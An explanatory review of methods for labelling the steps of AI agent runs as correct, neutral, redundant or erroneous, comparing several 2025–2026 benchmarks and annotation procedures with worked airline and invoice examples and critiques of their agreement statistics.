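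The criteria for each label are:

- **+1, correct and effective.** The step is factually correct and clearly advances the task. It may call the right tool, interpret a result correctly, add information that reduces uncertainty, or find an earlier error and correct it.
- **0, neutral or exploratory.** The step is reasonable but has little or no effect on progress. Examples are an unavoidable external failure, a restatement without new insight, and an action whose value is unclear.
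- **−1, incorrect or harmful.** The step is false or counterproductive. Examples are a misread tool result, invented evidence, a policy violation, and a failed action repeated without a real change of strategy.

A request to a valid address that returns a "page not found" error (404) is neutral, because the agent could not have known that the page was missing. If the agent repeats the request and gets the same error, the second request is typically −1. The redundant restatement stays at 0 because it contains no mistake, though Fan and colleagues, in their analysis of judges' errors, also give −1 to redundant attempts that cause inefficiency. As in PRM800K, the amount of repetition can decide the label.

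The rule on repeated failures doesn't suit every kind of failure. In the flight run, step 6 repeats the request that failed in step 5 and gets the data. An annotator applying the rule literally could mark the retry as −1 because the strategy hasn't changed, but a plain retry is the best response to a brief network fault. The word "typically" in Fan and colleagues' prompt for automated judges leaves room for this exception, but the prompt doesn't state it.

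That prompt contains other special cases. A false statement may be neutral if nothing later depends on it. An opening greeting from the agent is labelled +1, though the task doesn't need it. Carrying out a user's specific instruction is also labelled +1, even if it departs from the overall goal.

With these rules, the flight run looks like this:

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the customer | +1 | A correct and useful call |
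| 2. Query FA-1002 | 0 | Possibly exploratory, with no effect on progress |
| 3. Query FA-1003 | +1 | Finds the flight in the request |
| 4. Query FA-1003 again | 0 | Redundant |
| 5. Request the fare record, network fault | 0 | An external failure |
| 6. Misread the policy, get the fare record | −1 | Contains a factual error |
| 7. Correct the misreading, offer the credit | +1 | Identifies and corrects an earlier error |
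| 8. Cancel for a credit | +1 | Completes the task |

The three steps labelled 0 are a possible check, a wasted turn and a network fault. Deleting every step labelled 0 to get rid of redundant ones could also remove sensible exploration and useful examples of how an agent responds to an external failure.

Step 6 is better labelled −1, because the agent misread a policy it had in front of it. It could arguably be a fourth zero, since the agent corrects the misreading before promising the customer anything, and an annotator might decide that nothing later relied on it. But the same prompt tells judges to avoid hindsight and use only the information available at each step. A judge who follows that instruction can't consider whether later steps relied on a false statement.

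### How one mistake spreads to later labels

Under the error-propagation rule of Fan and colleagues, every later step that depends on a mistake is also labelled −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to a subtask that doesn't depend on it. In step 7 of the flight run, the agent corrects the misreading, so steps 7 and 8 are both +1.

Now suppose the agent never rereads the policy. The run might continue as follows:

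| Step | Judged alone | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Offer a full refund | −1 | −1 |
| 8. Look up the customer's payment card | +1 | −1 |
| 9. Look up the same card again | 0 | −1 |
| 10. Cancel FA-1003 and refund the card | −1 | −1 |
| 11. Answer a new question about baggage on another trip | +1 | +1 |

Step 8 correctly calls the right tool, but it is part of giving a refund that the airline doesn't owe, so its label becomes −1. Step 9's label also becomes −1, although the step is only redundant. Step 11 keeps its label because the baggage question is unrelated to the refund.

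A good argument for treating step 8 this way is that a careful lookup brings the agent closer to paying out money by mistake, and a reward model that scored it as fully correct could encourage an agent to carry out bad plans competently. The rule also spares annotators from having to judge how well an agent is doing something it shouldn't be doing at all.

The drawback is that the label no longer shows what, if anything, was wrong with the step itself. Developers who use −1 to decide which steps a model should not learn to reproduce will discard a sound lookup. They also can't tell from the labels that step 9 was redundant. It would be safer to record separately whether the step is sound on its own and whether it rests on an uncorrected mistake. Developers could then apply the rule afterwards if they wanted, without losing the original judgments.

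One of the benchmark's real runs shows how a correction ends the penalty. A customer with a delayed flight claims to be a Gold member, and the agent offers compensation without checking. It then looks up the account, finds that the membership is "regular", raises the discrepancy with the customer and transfers the case to a human. The experts marked only the unchecked offer as −1. Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, acting as a judge, accepted every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught the mistaken offer and accepted the account lookup, but marked the three remaining steps as wrong, partly because it misread the agent's request for details as a promise to pay.

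In mathematics, many researchers use a blunter rule and give no credit to any step after the first mistake. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) removes these later steps from the training data on the ground that their validity "becomes irrelevant". *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) counts all steps after the first mistake as incorrect in its evaluation, but concedes that this may not match how reasoning works.

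Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, object that recent models often notice a mistake and recover. They use two rules. "Error propagation" makes a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, and "error cessation" makes a step correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors. To see whether existing reward models could handle recovery, they collected solutions that all had correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model made a mistake and then corrected it. The reward models had to recognise the solutions as correct:

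| Reward model | No mistakes | Mistake, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Some of this drop may be justified, since the corrected solutions do contain wrong steps, which a step scorer should mark down. But a drop from 79% to 27% suggests that the weakest scorer rarely gives a solution credit for recovering. Training with such a scorer would give an agent little reward for doing what the flight agent does in step 7.

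Fan and colleagues' rule avoids this problem as long as the agent's correction is explicit or its next subtask is clearly independent. In their ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes, one evaluator did better without the propagation rule and two did worse. Three evaluators with mixed results are too few to show that the rule helps in general. The main argument for it is that it makes the labels more consistent.

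### How the experts worked

The annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. They completed a tutorial and passed a proficiency test before starting. Two of them labelled each trajectory independently, then resolved any disagreements through discussion.

Annotators in pilot studies found many steps ambiguous, especially in GAIA and τ²-Bench. Fan and colleagues therefore gave annotators official solutions to the tasks and suggested labels from three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They told the annotators to check each step themselves rather than simply accept the suggestions.

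The final labels matched those of each of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign of independent judgment. This shows that the experts didn't copy all their labels from any one model. But both experts saw the same suggestions, so a persuasive but wrong suggestion could lead them to the same mistake and raise their agreement. When annotators worked again without the model references, agreement was 84.06%, down from 89.1%. The drop is consistent with the references increasing agreement, but it doesn't show whether they improved the labels.

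The benchmark also tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges. If the experts had relied heavily on these two models' suggestions, both should have scored unusually well. They matched the final labels on 70% to 73% of steps, depending on the settings, while Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, which made no suggestions, reached 81.6% with extended reasoning. Any advantage the two models gained from making the suggestions was therefore modest.

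### How common neutral steps are

Neutral steps are rare in all four datasets:

| Dataset | Neutral steps in failed runs | Neutral steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| GAIA | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| BFCL | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| τ²-Bench | 4.7% | 2.6% |

Weighted by run length, these figures imply that about 63% of the 8,509 steps are correct, 32% are wrong and 5% (roughly 450) are neutral.

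The share of neutral steps is highest in failed runs on HotpotQA and GAIA, where agents search for information and often can't know beforehand which search will help. These figures probably understate how much unproductive work failed runs contain, because the propagation rule changes a neutral step to −1 when it depends on an uncorrected mistake, as in step 9 of the alternative flight run. In failed runs on these two datasets, more than 60% of the steps are −1, and many first errors occur at the first step. The published shares don't show how many of those −1 steps were redundant in themselves.

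The share of correct steps also needs careful interpretation. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five agents, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues explain that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could make a long series of mistakes.

### What 89.1% agreement can show

The two experts gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. This is good agreement for such a difficult task. But Fan and colleagues report agreement only over all steps, not for each label, so readers can tell very little about how well the experts agreed on the neutral label.

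Suppose the experts disagreed about every one of the roughly 5.3% of steps that ended up neutral. They would still reach the reported agreement if they matched on 94.1% of the other steps:

0.053 × 0 + 0.947 × 0.941 ≈ 0.891.

If the experts had instead agreed on every neutral step, they would have needed to agree on only 88.5% of the other steps. Kappa would not separate these cases well either, because it depends on the overall agreement and how often each expert used each label, which would be nearly the same in both cases.

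The propagation rule makes the overall figure even harder to interpret, because the 8,509 labels contain fewer than 8,509 independent judgments. Once both experts decide that an early step contains a mistake the agent never corrects, they will agree on all the dependent steps without judging each one separately. In a long failed run, that one shared decision can produce ten or more matching labels. A disagreement about whether the agent corrected its mistake can likewise produce a long series of mismatches.

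A table showing how often one expert chose 0 when the other chose +1, 0 or −1 would settle the matter. Fan and colleagues could produce it from the double labels they already have.

### Judges often accept neutral steps as correct

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges and looked closely at two, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and the open-source Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Both gave too many +1 labels, Qwen more often than Gemini. Both had more trouble with neutral steps than with correct or wrong ones. When they mislabelled a neutral step, they frequently called it correct. A judge used to clean training data will therefore probably accept many redundant steps as correct.

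Fan and colleagues' explanation is that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses or ignores the evidence it found. This is hard to reconcile with their instruction to avoid hindsight. If a search looks reasonable when the agent makes it but finds nothing useful, a judge that follows the instruction cannot distinguish it from a search that succeeds. Some of the judges' "errors" on neutral steps may therefore come from following the instruction more strictly than the experts did.

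This weakness barely affects the benchmark's two main scores. Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so a judge that never used the label could still match the experts on up to 95% of steps. The first-error score does not depend on whether a step is labelled 0 or +1. The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with extended reasoning, scored 81.6% on steps and 65.8% on first errors. A judge that called every step correct would score about 63% on steps, and eight of the eleven open-source models did worse.

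### Choosing between several runs

Step labels can help choose the best of several attempts at the same task. Fan and colleagues tested this on GAIA with eight runs per task. An outcome-only method chose the first run that the model judged successful. A second method chose the run with the most positive steps, and a third chose the run with the highest share of positive steps. A two-stage method filtered the runs by predicted outcome, then used the step labels to choose among those that remained.

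| Model | Outcome only | Two-stage | Highest share positive | Most positive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 45.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 43.4% | 47.2% | 41.5% |

Taking the most common answer among the eight runs gave 49.1%, and a perfect selector would have reached 77.4%. The two-stage method beat the outcome-only method for all five models, so the step labels seem to add useful information, but the gains are uneven. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 53 tasks, in which one task is worth almost two points. If so, the improvement is eight tasks for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking but only one for Gemini and one for DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning.

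The share of positive steps worked better than their number for every model. Counting positive steps favours long runs, as does adding up step scores. Using the share removes that advantage, and each redundant step lowers the run's score as long as the judge labels it neutral.

But both scores treat a neutral step the same as a wrong one, since neither is positive. A run with eight correct steps and two redundant ones gets the same score as a run with eight correct steps and two policy violations. Both columns would be unchanged if the judges had merged 0 and −1 into one label, so they offer no evidence that separating redundant steps from wrong ones helps to choose a better run.

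## Marking redundant steps in successful runs

Once a run has succeeded, the annotator only has to find the steps the agent could have done without. Hu and colleagues built RedundancyBench, a set of 200 successful runs in which human experts marked the redundant steps, to test whether language models can find the same ones.

### The runs and the four types

Hu and colleagues ran one model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, on airline, retail and telecoms tasks from τ²-Bench, the customer service benchmark that Fan and colleagues also used. This gave 278 runs. They kept only the 200 successful ones because failed runs often lack a coherent line of reasoning towards the goal, so measuring their efficiency means little.

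They then inserted artificial redundant steps to imitate unexpected events, because the fixed tools in τ²-Bench limit how many occur naturally. An inserted step may be easier to spot than a natural one, since the agent's later thoughts don't reflect it, and the published scores don't separate inserted steps from natural ones.

The guideline divides redundant steps into four types: abnormal, duplicated, incorrect and exploratory. An abnormal call fails by accident. A duplicated call has the same tool, inputs and output as an earlier one. An incorrect call is off-task or can't run. An exploratory call is part of the agent's search for a way to do the task but doesn't directly contribute to the result.

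In the flight run, step 2 is exploratory, step 4 is duplicated and step 5 is abnormal. The scheme's four types cover only tool calls, so it has no label for the repeated thought in step 8 or the misread policy in step 6.

The types can overlap. If the query for FA-1002 had hit a network fault, it would have been both exploratory and abnormal. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which deals with agents that work with images, sorts unnecessary calls into repeated, off-goal, wrong-tool and unused. It avoids overlap by ranking the categories in a fixed order and assigning each call to the first that applies. Keeping the categories separate made it possible to see that a training penalty cut repeated calls from 13.5% of all calls to 1.0%, but that choosing the wrong tool remained the largest source of waste.

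*MemGUI-Agent* (2026), a project on mobile phone agents, also has a model label the steps of successful runs, but it uses one label, "unreasonable", for both redundant and incorrect steps. It separately records each step's impact as positive, negative or neutral. A developer could probably recover most of the redundant steps by selecting the unreasonable steps with neutral impact.

### Three rounds of annotation

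In the first round, a program marked candidate steps using three rules. It looked for calls that matched an earlier call in both input and result, calls outside the task's reference list of correct actions, and error phrases such as "Network timeout".

In the second round, Hu and colleagues divided the marked runs equally among six experts in AI agents. When a rule had failed, the expert recorded the step, explained the failure, relabelled it and rated their confidence in the new label. The experts discussed uncertain cases as a group.

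In the third round, each expert reviewed some of another's work. If the two disagreed severely, the experts discussed the problem and refined the guideline, and the first expert relabelled the runs until they reached consensus.

A run took about an hour to annotate, because an expert had to follow the logical links between steps and a run could exceed 60 steps. At that rate, one pass over all 200 runs takes about 33 hours per expert. Hu and colleagues found the judgments difficult even with the detailed guideline.

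### What the first round may do to the labels

Rule-based marks save time and give every expert the same starting point. But accepting a mark takes less work than rejecting it, because experts have to write an explanation for each rejection. After an hour with a long run, a tired expert might let a doubtful mark stand.

The reference list is the biggest concern. τ²-Bench supplies a sequence of correct actions for each task so that a program can check whether the agent succeeded, but other sequences may work too. Suppose the list for the flight run contained only the account lookup, the fare record and the cancellation. The rule would mark both queries for FA-1003 as redundant, and an expert would have to restore step 3. The same problem arises when experts imagine a shortest path, but with a reference list they all start from the same path, so their labels could agree closely and still be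 wrong.

The other two rules have smaller flaws. The matching rule misses two different calls that return the same information. The keyword rule could mark a harmless message in a telecoms run, where the customer may have called about a network fault.

Hu and colleagues report no agreement coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa. One can't be calculated from the third round either, because the reviewers started from another expert's finished labels. Fan and colleagues' two experts at least labelled each run separately before discussing it. For RedundancyBench, it is unknown how often two experts would pick the same redundant steps if both started from an unmarked run. Scoring the program's original marks against the final labels would also show how much the experts changed.

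### Asking a model to find the redundant steps

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the older GPT-4o in three ways. In the first, the model gets the task and a single step to judge. In the second, it also gets the three steps before and the three after. In the third, it gets the whole run and has to identify all the redundant steps in one answer.

For each run, precision is the share of flagged steps that are redundant, and recall is the share of redundant steps that the model flags. They combine into

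F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a model flags steps 3, 4, 5 and 6 of the flight run, it has found two of the three redundant steps and wrongly flagged two others. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. The step score is the average F1 over all runs. F1 is undefined for a run without redundant steps, because calculating recall would mean dividing by zero. If the scoring program counts such runs as zero, even a perfect model can't reach 100%.

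A simpler score measures how often the model correctly decides whether a run contains any redundant step at all. All figures are percentages:

| Model | What it sees | Airline F1 | Retail F1 | Telecom F1 | Average F1 | Whole-run verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | One step | 3.4 | 5.9 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Seven steps | 18.7 | 7.9 | 46.3 | 24.3 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole run | 21.0 | 8.0 | 57.3 | 28.8 | 71.8 |
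| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One step | 3.5 | 1.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Seven steps | 19.3 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 24.9 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Whole run | 19.1 | 5.8 | 43.7 | 22.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o | One step | 9.7 | 4.6 | 20.2 | 11.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | Seven steps | 18.7 | 8.1 | 34.7 | 20.5 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | Whole run | 12.5 | 4.0 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 47.3 |

Four of the GPT-5.4 averages in this table differ from those in the first version of Hu and colleagues' paper (May 2026). The paper gives average F1 scores of 4.25%, 15.08% and 16.69%, but its domain scores average 7.44%, 24.30% and 28.79%. It also gives an average of 66.06% for whole-run verdicts when GPT-5.4 sees the whole run, but the domain scores average 71.77%. All four misprints match the result of counting the airline score twice and leaving out telecom. For example, (21.03 + 8.03 + 21.03) / 3 is 16.70.

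The error changes two of the paper's findings. The best F1 is GPT-5.4's 28.8%, not the 24.88% reported for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both are poor, and close to the 24% that Slinko and colleagues' critic scored on unnecessary coding steps. Hu and colleagues also conclude that a moderate amount of context works best, which holds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 did best on both measures with the whole run.

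Even for the two models that did worse with the whole run, the added context may not be the reason. In that setting the model labels every step in one answer, while in the other two settings it answers a separate question about each step. Giving the model the whole run but asking about one step at a time would show which difference matters.

The one-step setting was bound to do badly, since nobody can recognise a duplicate without seeing the original. The window may also leave out the original, because the prompts treat a tool call and its result as separate entries, so seven entries may contain only two or three calls. The window prompt's instruction is to judge the marked entry, but its final question is whether "this trajectory" contains redundant actions, so a model could answer yes because of a neighbouring step. All three prompts include an instruction to mark suspicious calls as redundant,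 which encourages false positives.

Whole-run verdicts are easier to get right, partly because a model can be right about the run while flagging the wrong step. They can also hide a tendency to flag too much. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of necessary steps will flag at least one step in 92% of clean 50-step runs. In retail, three of the six results with a window or a whole run are exactly 43.18%. A judge that marked every run as containing a redundant step would get this score if 43.18% of the retail runs did contain one.

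*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found much better results on a simpler question, whether a web agent had repeated actions unnecessarily at any point in the run. On 292 runs with expert labels, every judge tested had an F1 between 84% and 90%. A model can therefore probably identify reliably which runs need trimming, but not which steps to cut.

### Supplying the reference actions

Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the reference list for each airline task. Its F1 rose from 9.7% to 22.9% with one step, from 18.7% to 20.9% with the window and from 12.5% to 24.4% with the whole run. (Their text mistakenly gives the one-step figures as the whole-run result.)

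They explain that the listed actions usually contribute to the task, so the list shows GPT-4o which steps are necessary. But in the first round of annotation, a program used the same list to mark redundant steps. GPT-4o may therefore have improved partly by reproducing the program's rule, which would raise its score even where the rule was wrong. Labels made without the list would give a fairer test. Even with the list, the scores remain low, so either the experts corrected many of the program's marks or GPT-4o used the list badly.

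### Replaying a run without a step

A more direct approach is to carry out the deletion test by replaying the run without the step. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, do this automatically for ALFWorld and for WebShop, a simulated online shop. Their method works through a successful run from the beginning. Let R be the steps already found redundant and D(t) the later steps that become impossible without step t. Step t is redundant if

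Z(τ without t, R and D(t)) = 1,

where Z is 1 if the run completes the task. The steps in D(t) then count as redundant too.

In one of their examples, an agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It visits and opens two drawers, finds no knife, and then sees one on the countertop. It takes the knife, walks to the sink, cleans it, walks to the side table and puts it down. Without the visit to the first drawer, the agent can't open it, so a single replay marks both actions as redundant. The same happens with the second drawer. Removing any of the other six actions makes the task fail.

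The steps in R stay removed, so this method can't mark both copies of a needed action as redundant, whereas Hu and colleagues' deletion formula can.

But replay can't test whether a lookup was needed, because the recorded actions work just as well without it. Wen and colleagues therefore label every lookup necessary. In the flight run, steps 1 to 6 are all lookups, so their method would keep the pointless query in step 4. The method is of little use for customer service runs like those in RedundancyBench.

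Replay also judges by hindsight, so it marks opening the drawers as redundant although the agent didn't yet know where the knife was.

Wen and colleagues used the replay labels to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to recognise redundant steps. On successful runs, its predictions matched the labels for 95.1% of steps in ALFWorld and 87.6% in WebShop. These accuracies aren't comparable with the F1 scores on RedundancyBench, because a model that labelled every step as necessary would also have high accuracy if redundant steps were rare. The small model was also trained on labels that follow a mechanical rule, while the RedundancyBench models had to match human judgment.

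Replay is much cheaper than expert annotation. In ALFWorld, it took 61 seconds per round of training, compared with 117 seconds for generating the runs, and needed no language model calls. However, it requires an environment that responds the same way every time, which a live website may not.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removal altogether because it puts the agent in a situation unlike any it would normally meet. It prefers resampling, in which the agent chooses its action at that step again and the run continues from there. Unlike replaying fixed actions, resampling can detect how a step influences later choices. In the flight run, for example, reading the fare record has no direct effect on the booking, but it determines whether the agent offers a refund or a credit. However, the agent may well choose the same lookup again, and the new runs take far more compute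 than a replay.

Replay also leaves the reasoning text untested. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) tests it by cutting a model's reasoning short, forcing it to answer immediately and checking whether the answer is still correct. This finds the largest share of the reasoning that could be cut from the end, but it misses redundant thoughts in the middle, such as a restatement just before a necessary calculation.

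### Removing edits from code

Removal tests suit coding agents well because a program can undo an edit and rerun the tests. In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) first try removing everything the agent changed between two test runs, then all its changes to one file, and finally single edits. They accept a removal only if the tests still pass and the final patch gets shorter. In one Linux kernel repair, only three of the 21 lines the agent had changed were needed.

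This shortened kernel patches from four agent systems by 17.9% to 32.9%. Language models trimming the same patches did worse. Gemini 3 Flash removed 2.1% to 5.5% of the code when given only the final patch, and 10.5% to 13.4% when given only the record of the run. In the second case, 25.5% to 44.9% of its attempts were invalid, for instance because the bug came back or the patch grew longer.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 6,728 successful patches for real Python problems from SWE-bench Verified. They traced each block of code to the step that wrote it, then undid the blocks one at a time. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in human developers' patches for the same problems.

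"Unneeded" here means only that the tests still passed without the block. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues checked further, 89% changed how the program behaved. The tests marked 33% of the developers' code blocks as unneeded, while a stricter check, which compared the program's behaviour with and without each block, marked only 3%. The stricter check favours developers because it treats their patch as the standard, but the gap still shows that the share of blocks marked unneeded depends heavily on how success is tested. A run that passes a weak test will therefore appear to contain more redundant steps than it does.

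The two studies disagree about where unneeded code comes from. Mathai and colleagues attribute it to abandoned ideas and temporary changes left from the agent's search. Goel and colleagues found that exploring, reproducing the bug and probing accounted for only about 4% of unneeded blocks (154 of 3,987), while steps where the agent wrote the fix accounted for 83%. Labelling may explain part of the difference, since a speculative edit can count as an attempted fix. The studies also used different agents and tasks. Either way, an annotator can't safely assume that code from a "fix" step is necessary.

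### Counting steps against an exact minimum

*DetourBench* (2026) measures redundancy without labelling individual steps. Its tasks take place in small artificial environments where a program can search every possible sequence of actions and find the shortest successful one. If the shortest sequence has L actions and the agent succeeded in C actions, the agent's efficiency is L/C. An agent that takes 15 actions when 12 would be enough scores 0.80.

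This means the annotator doesn't have to guess the ideal path. It also avoids penalising necessary checks, because the environment prevents an agent from finishing until it has read the evidence the decision requires. Across 25 tasks, five models averaged between 0.80 and 0.89 on their successful runs, so 11% to 20% of their actions were beyond the minimum.

Some of those extra actions were probably reasonable. The program can go straight to the right one of several similar records, while the agent may have to open a few to find it. *DetourBench* doesn't separate this sensible searching from avoidable detours. In a related experiment with 40 pairs of tasks, its developers removed one sentence that pointed the agent to a useful view of the records. The agents then read an average of 2.9 more irrelevant provisions per run, although the correct answer and the shortest path had not changed.

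## Separating exploration from error in failed runs

Annotators can't use the deletion test on a failed run because there is no successful result to check a step against. They usually start from the failure and work back to the decision that caused it. This is difficult because an agent looking for the cause of a problem makes wrong guesses, many of them reasonable to try.

### When a wrong guess becomes an error

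In this invented run, a coding agent has to correct a shop's invoices. A $100 item with 7% tax should come to $107.00, but the invoice shows $114.49 because the code adds the tax twice.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either the tax rate is wrong or the code adds the tax twice. | Open the settings file | The rate is 7% |
| 2 | Another file may override the rate. | Search for overrides | None found |
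| 3 | Something must still be overriding the rate, so I'll compensate. | Calculate which rate gives $107.00 | 3.44% |
| 4 | I'll use 3.44%. | Change the rate in the settings file | File saved |
| 5 | I'll check the total. | Run the invoice test | Passes |
| 6 | I'll check the total. | Run the same test | Passes |
| 7 | The total is right. | Submit the fix | A final test fails because the invoice shows 3.44% tax |

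Steps 1 to 4 all involve the guess that something is wrong with the rate. In steps 1 and 2 the agent tests it with quick checks that could prove it wrong. Exploration turns into error at step 3, when the agent treats the guess as a fact even though both results count against it, and stops considering the other explanation.

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) makes the same distinction. Under its guideline, a step is an error only when the agent "has settled on a flawed direction", not while it is exploring several hypotheses, even if some of them are wrong. The error can be in the reasoning or the execution, so step 3 counts even though it doesn't change the code.

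*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for an error. The agent must commit to a decision rather than just read something, the decision must be wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it must lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Steps 1 and 2 don't meet the first condition, while step 3 meets all three.

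Under the guideline in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators don't penalise individual failed searches, because trying different phrasings is "a natural exploration process". They do mark a tool error that the agent fails to handle properly, if it leads to the run's failure.

### Tracing back from the failing test

Li and colleagues developed a full annotation procedure for CodeTraceBench, their benchmark of about 3,320 labelled runs by coding agents, and did the annotation themselves. Each annotator took a set of tasks and labelled all the runs on them, which came from 15 combinations of model and agent framework (the program that connects a model to its tools). The annotator also had the reference solution and could enter the environment where the agent had worked. Seeing many runs on the same task partly makes up for a failed run's lack of a successful ending,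 because another agent may have solved the task.

The redundant and trial-and-error labels described earlier apply only to successful runs. In failed runs, the annotators trace backward:

1. Start from the failing test and find the step that produced the error.
2. Ask which earlier decision led to that step.
3. Repeat until the earlier steps contain no error, or the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions.

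The earliest decision in the chain is the "error-critical step". The annotators also give it a type, such as an incorrect hypothesis, an edit in the wrong place or unproductive looping.

In the invoice run, the final test fails because the invoice shows 3.44%. The agent put that figure in the settings file in step 4, based on its conclusion in step 3. Steps 1 and 2 contain no error, so the chain ends at step 3. This procedure keeps most exploration from being labelled as error without anyone having to judge it. An idea that an agent tries and abandons didn't lead to the failure, so it never appears in the chain.

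Three rules cover difficult cases:

- **Setup failures.** Outside failures, such as network timeouts, count as incorrect only if they were avoidable, which annotators check in the environment itself. That can show that a better path existed, but not that the agent had any reason to look for it.
- **Several faulty stages.** Annotators divide each run into stages, such as installing dependencies, inspecting code and patching. If more than one stage contains incorrect steps, they hold the earliest stage with an error-critical step responsible. This is simple to apply, but a later, unrelated mistake might have caused the failure anyway.
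- **Ambiguous steps.** Annotators mark a doubtful step as incorrect and note the ambiguity. A partly correct patch is one example. This default works against exploration, because a partly correct patch may be a sensible first attempt.

The procedure also makes a label depend on how the run ends. Suppose the agent had undone the 3.44% rate after step 5, found the doubled tax and fixed it. The run would have succeeded, and step 4 would be labelled "trial-and-error". In the failed run, the same edit is labelled incorrect. Developers who train a scorer on both kinds of run will give it the same edit with two different labels.

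Two annotators independently labelled a random 15% of the runs to test reliability. Cohen's kappa for the error-critical step was 0.73, which is good agreement for runs that are often dozens of steps long. But the annotators had designed the scheme themselves, and outsiders might agree less. Li and colleagues give no agreement figure for the redundant and trial-and-error labels.

### Ineffective steps in solved and unsolved runs

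Li and colleagues also divided the steps of each run into three groups. The exploration figures below are what remains after subtracting the other two:

| Kind of step | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes to the code or environment | 30% | 21% |
| Useful exploration | 48% | 39% |
| Ineffective steps | 22% | 40% |

They conclude that agents in failed runs still gather relevant information but don't turn it into correct changes. The table only moderately supports this. Useful exploration and correct changes both fall by nine points, although the proportional fall is smaller for useful exploration.

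The rise from 22% to 40% is also hard to interpret. "Ineffective" appears to combine wrong steps with redundant ones, so the figures don't show which kind increased. The analysis relies on an automated tool whose F1 score against the human labels was only 46% to 48%. The "unuseful" label also depends partly on hindsight. Good information often goes unused in a failed run, so some of the increase may be a result of the failure rather than a cause.

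### The limits of a counterfactual definition

Wang and colleagues applied their guideline to 102 failed coding runs, which average about 52 steps. Two annotators labelled every run independently and reached a kappa of 0.78. They then discussed their disagreements, and a third expert helped settle the rest.

The annotators were looking for the "earliest decisive error". With Z = 1 for success, as before, step t is decisive if there is some replacement for it such that

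Z(steps before t, replacement for t, new continuation) = 1.

Taken literally, this definition would nearly always select the first step. In the invoice run, the agent could have succeeded if someone had replaced step 1 with the thought "the code adds the tax twice" and a search for the duplicate. Step 1 would then be the earliest decisive error, although there is nothing wrong with it. Annotators therefore can't use the definition to separate exploration from error and have to use the rule about settling on a direction instead.

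In a further check on 30 runs, the annotators replaced the labelled step with a corrected one, without consulting the reference solution, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded, which is good evidence that the agent could still have avoided the failure at that point. But the same correction one step earlier would probably have worked too, so the check doesn't show that the annotators put the boundary in the right place. Restarting the agent several times from just before the labelled step, without a correction, would help. If it often chose a better direction, the earlier steps had not committed it to the wrong one.

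The sample also favours clear cases. Wang and colleagues began with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks or unfair tests, which left 364. They then kept only the runs with exactly one failing test, because multiple failures may have separate causes. That removed another 262 runs, including many where a single first error would have been hardest to find.

### Labels drafted by a model and finalised by people

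Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled a much larger set of 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents complete by typing commands. About 71% of the runs came from the data that Li and colleagues had released.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and cited evidence for them. Two people then read the whole run, checked the evidence and decided every label. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. Starting from a draft made careful annotation practical for more than 63,000 steps, but seeing the same draft may also have raised the two people's agreement, as the suggested labels may have done in Fan and colleagues' benchmark.

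Zhao and colleagues don't report how often people changed the draft. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) also showed annotators suggestions from models, but they do report how often the final labels matched them. The final label for the step that caused the failure matched a given model's suggestion in 31% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task, so the annotators evidently didn't just copy one model.

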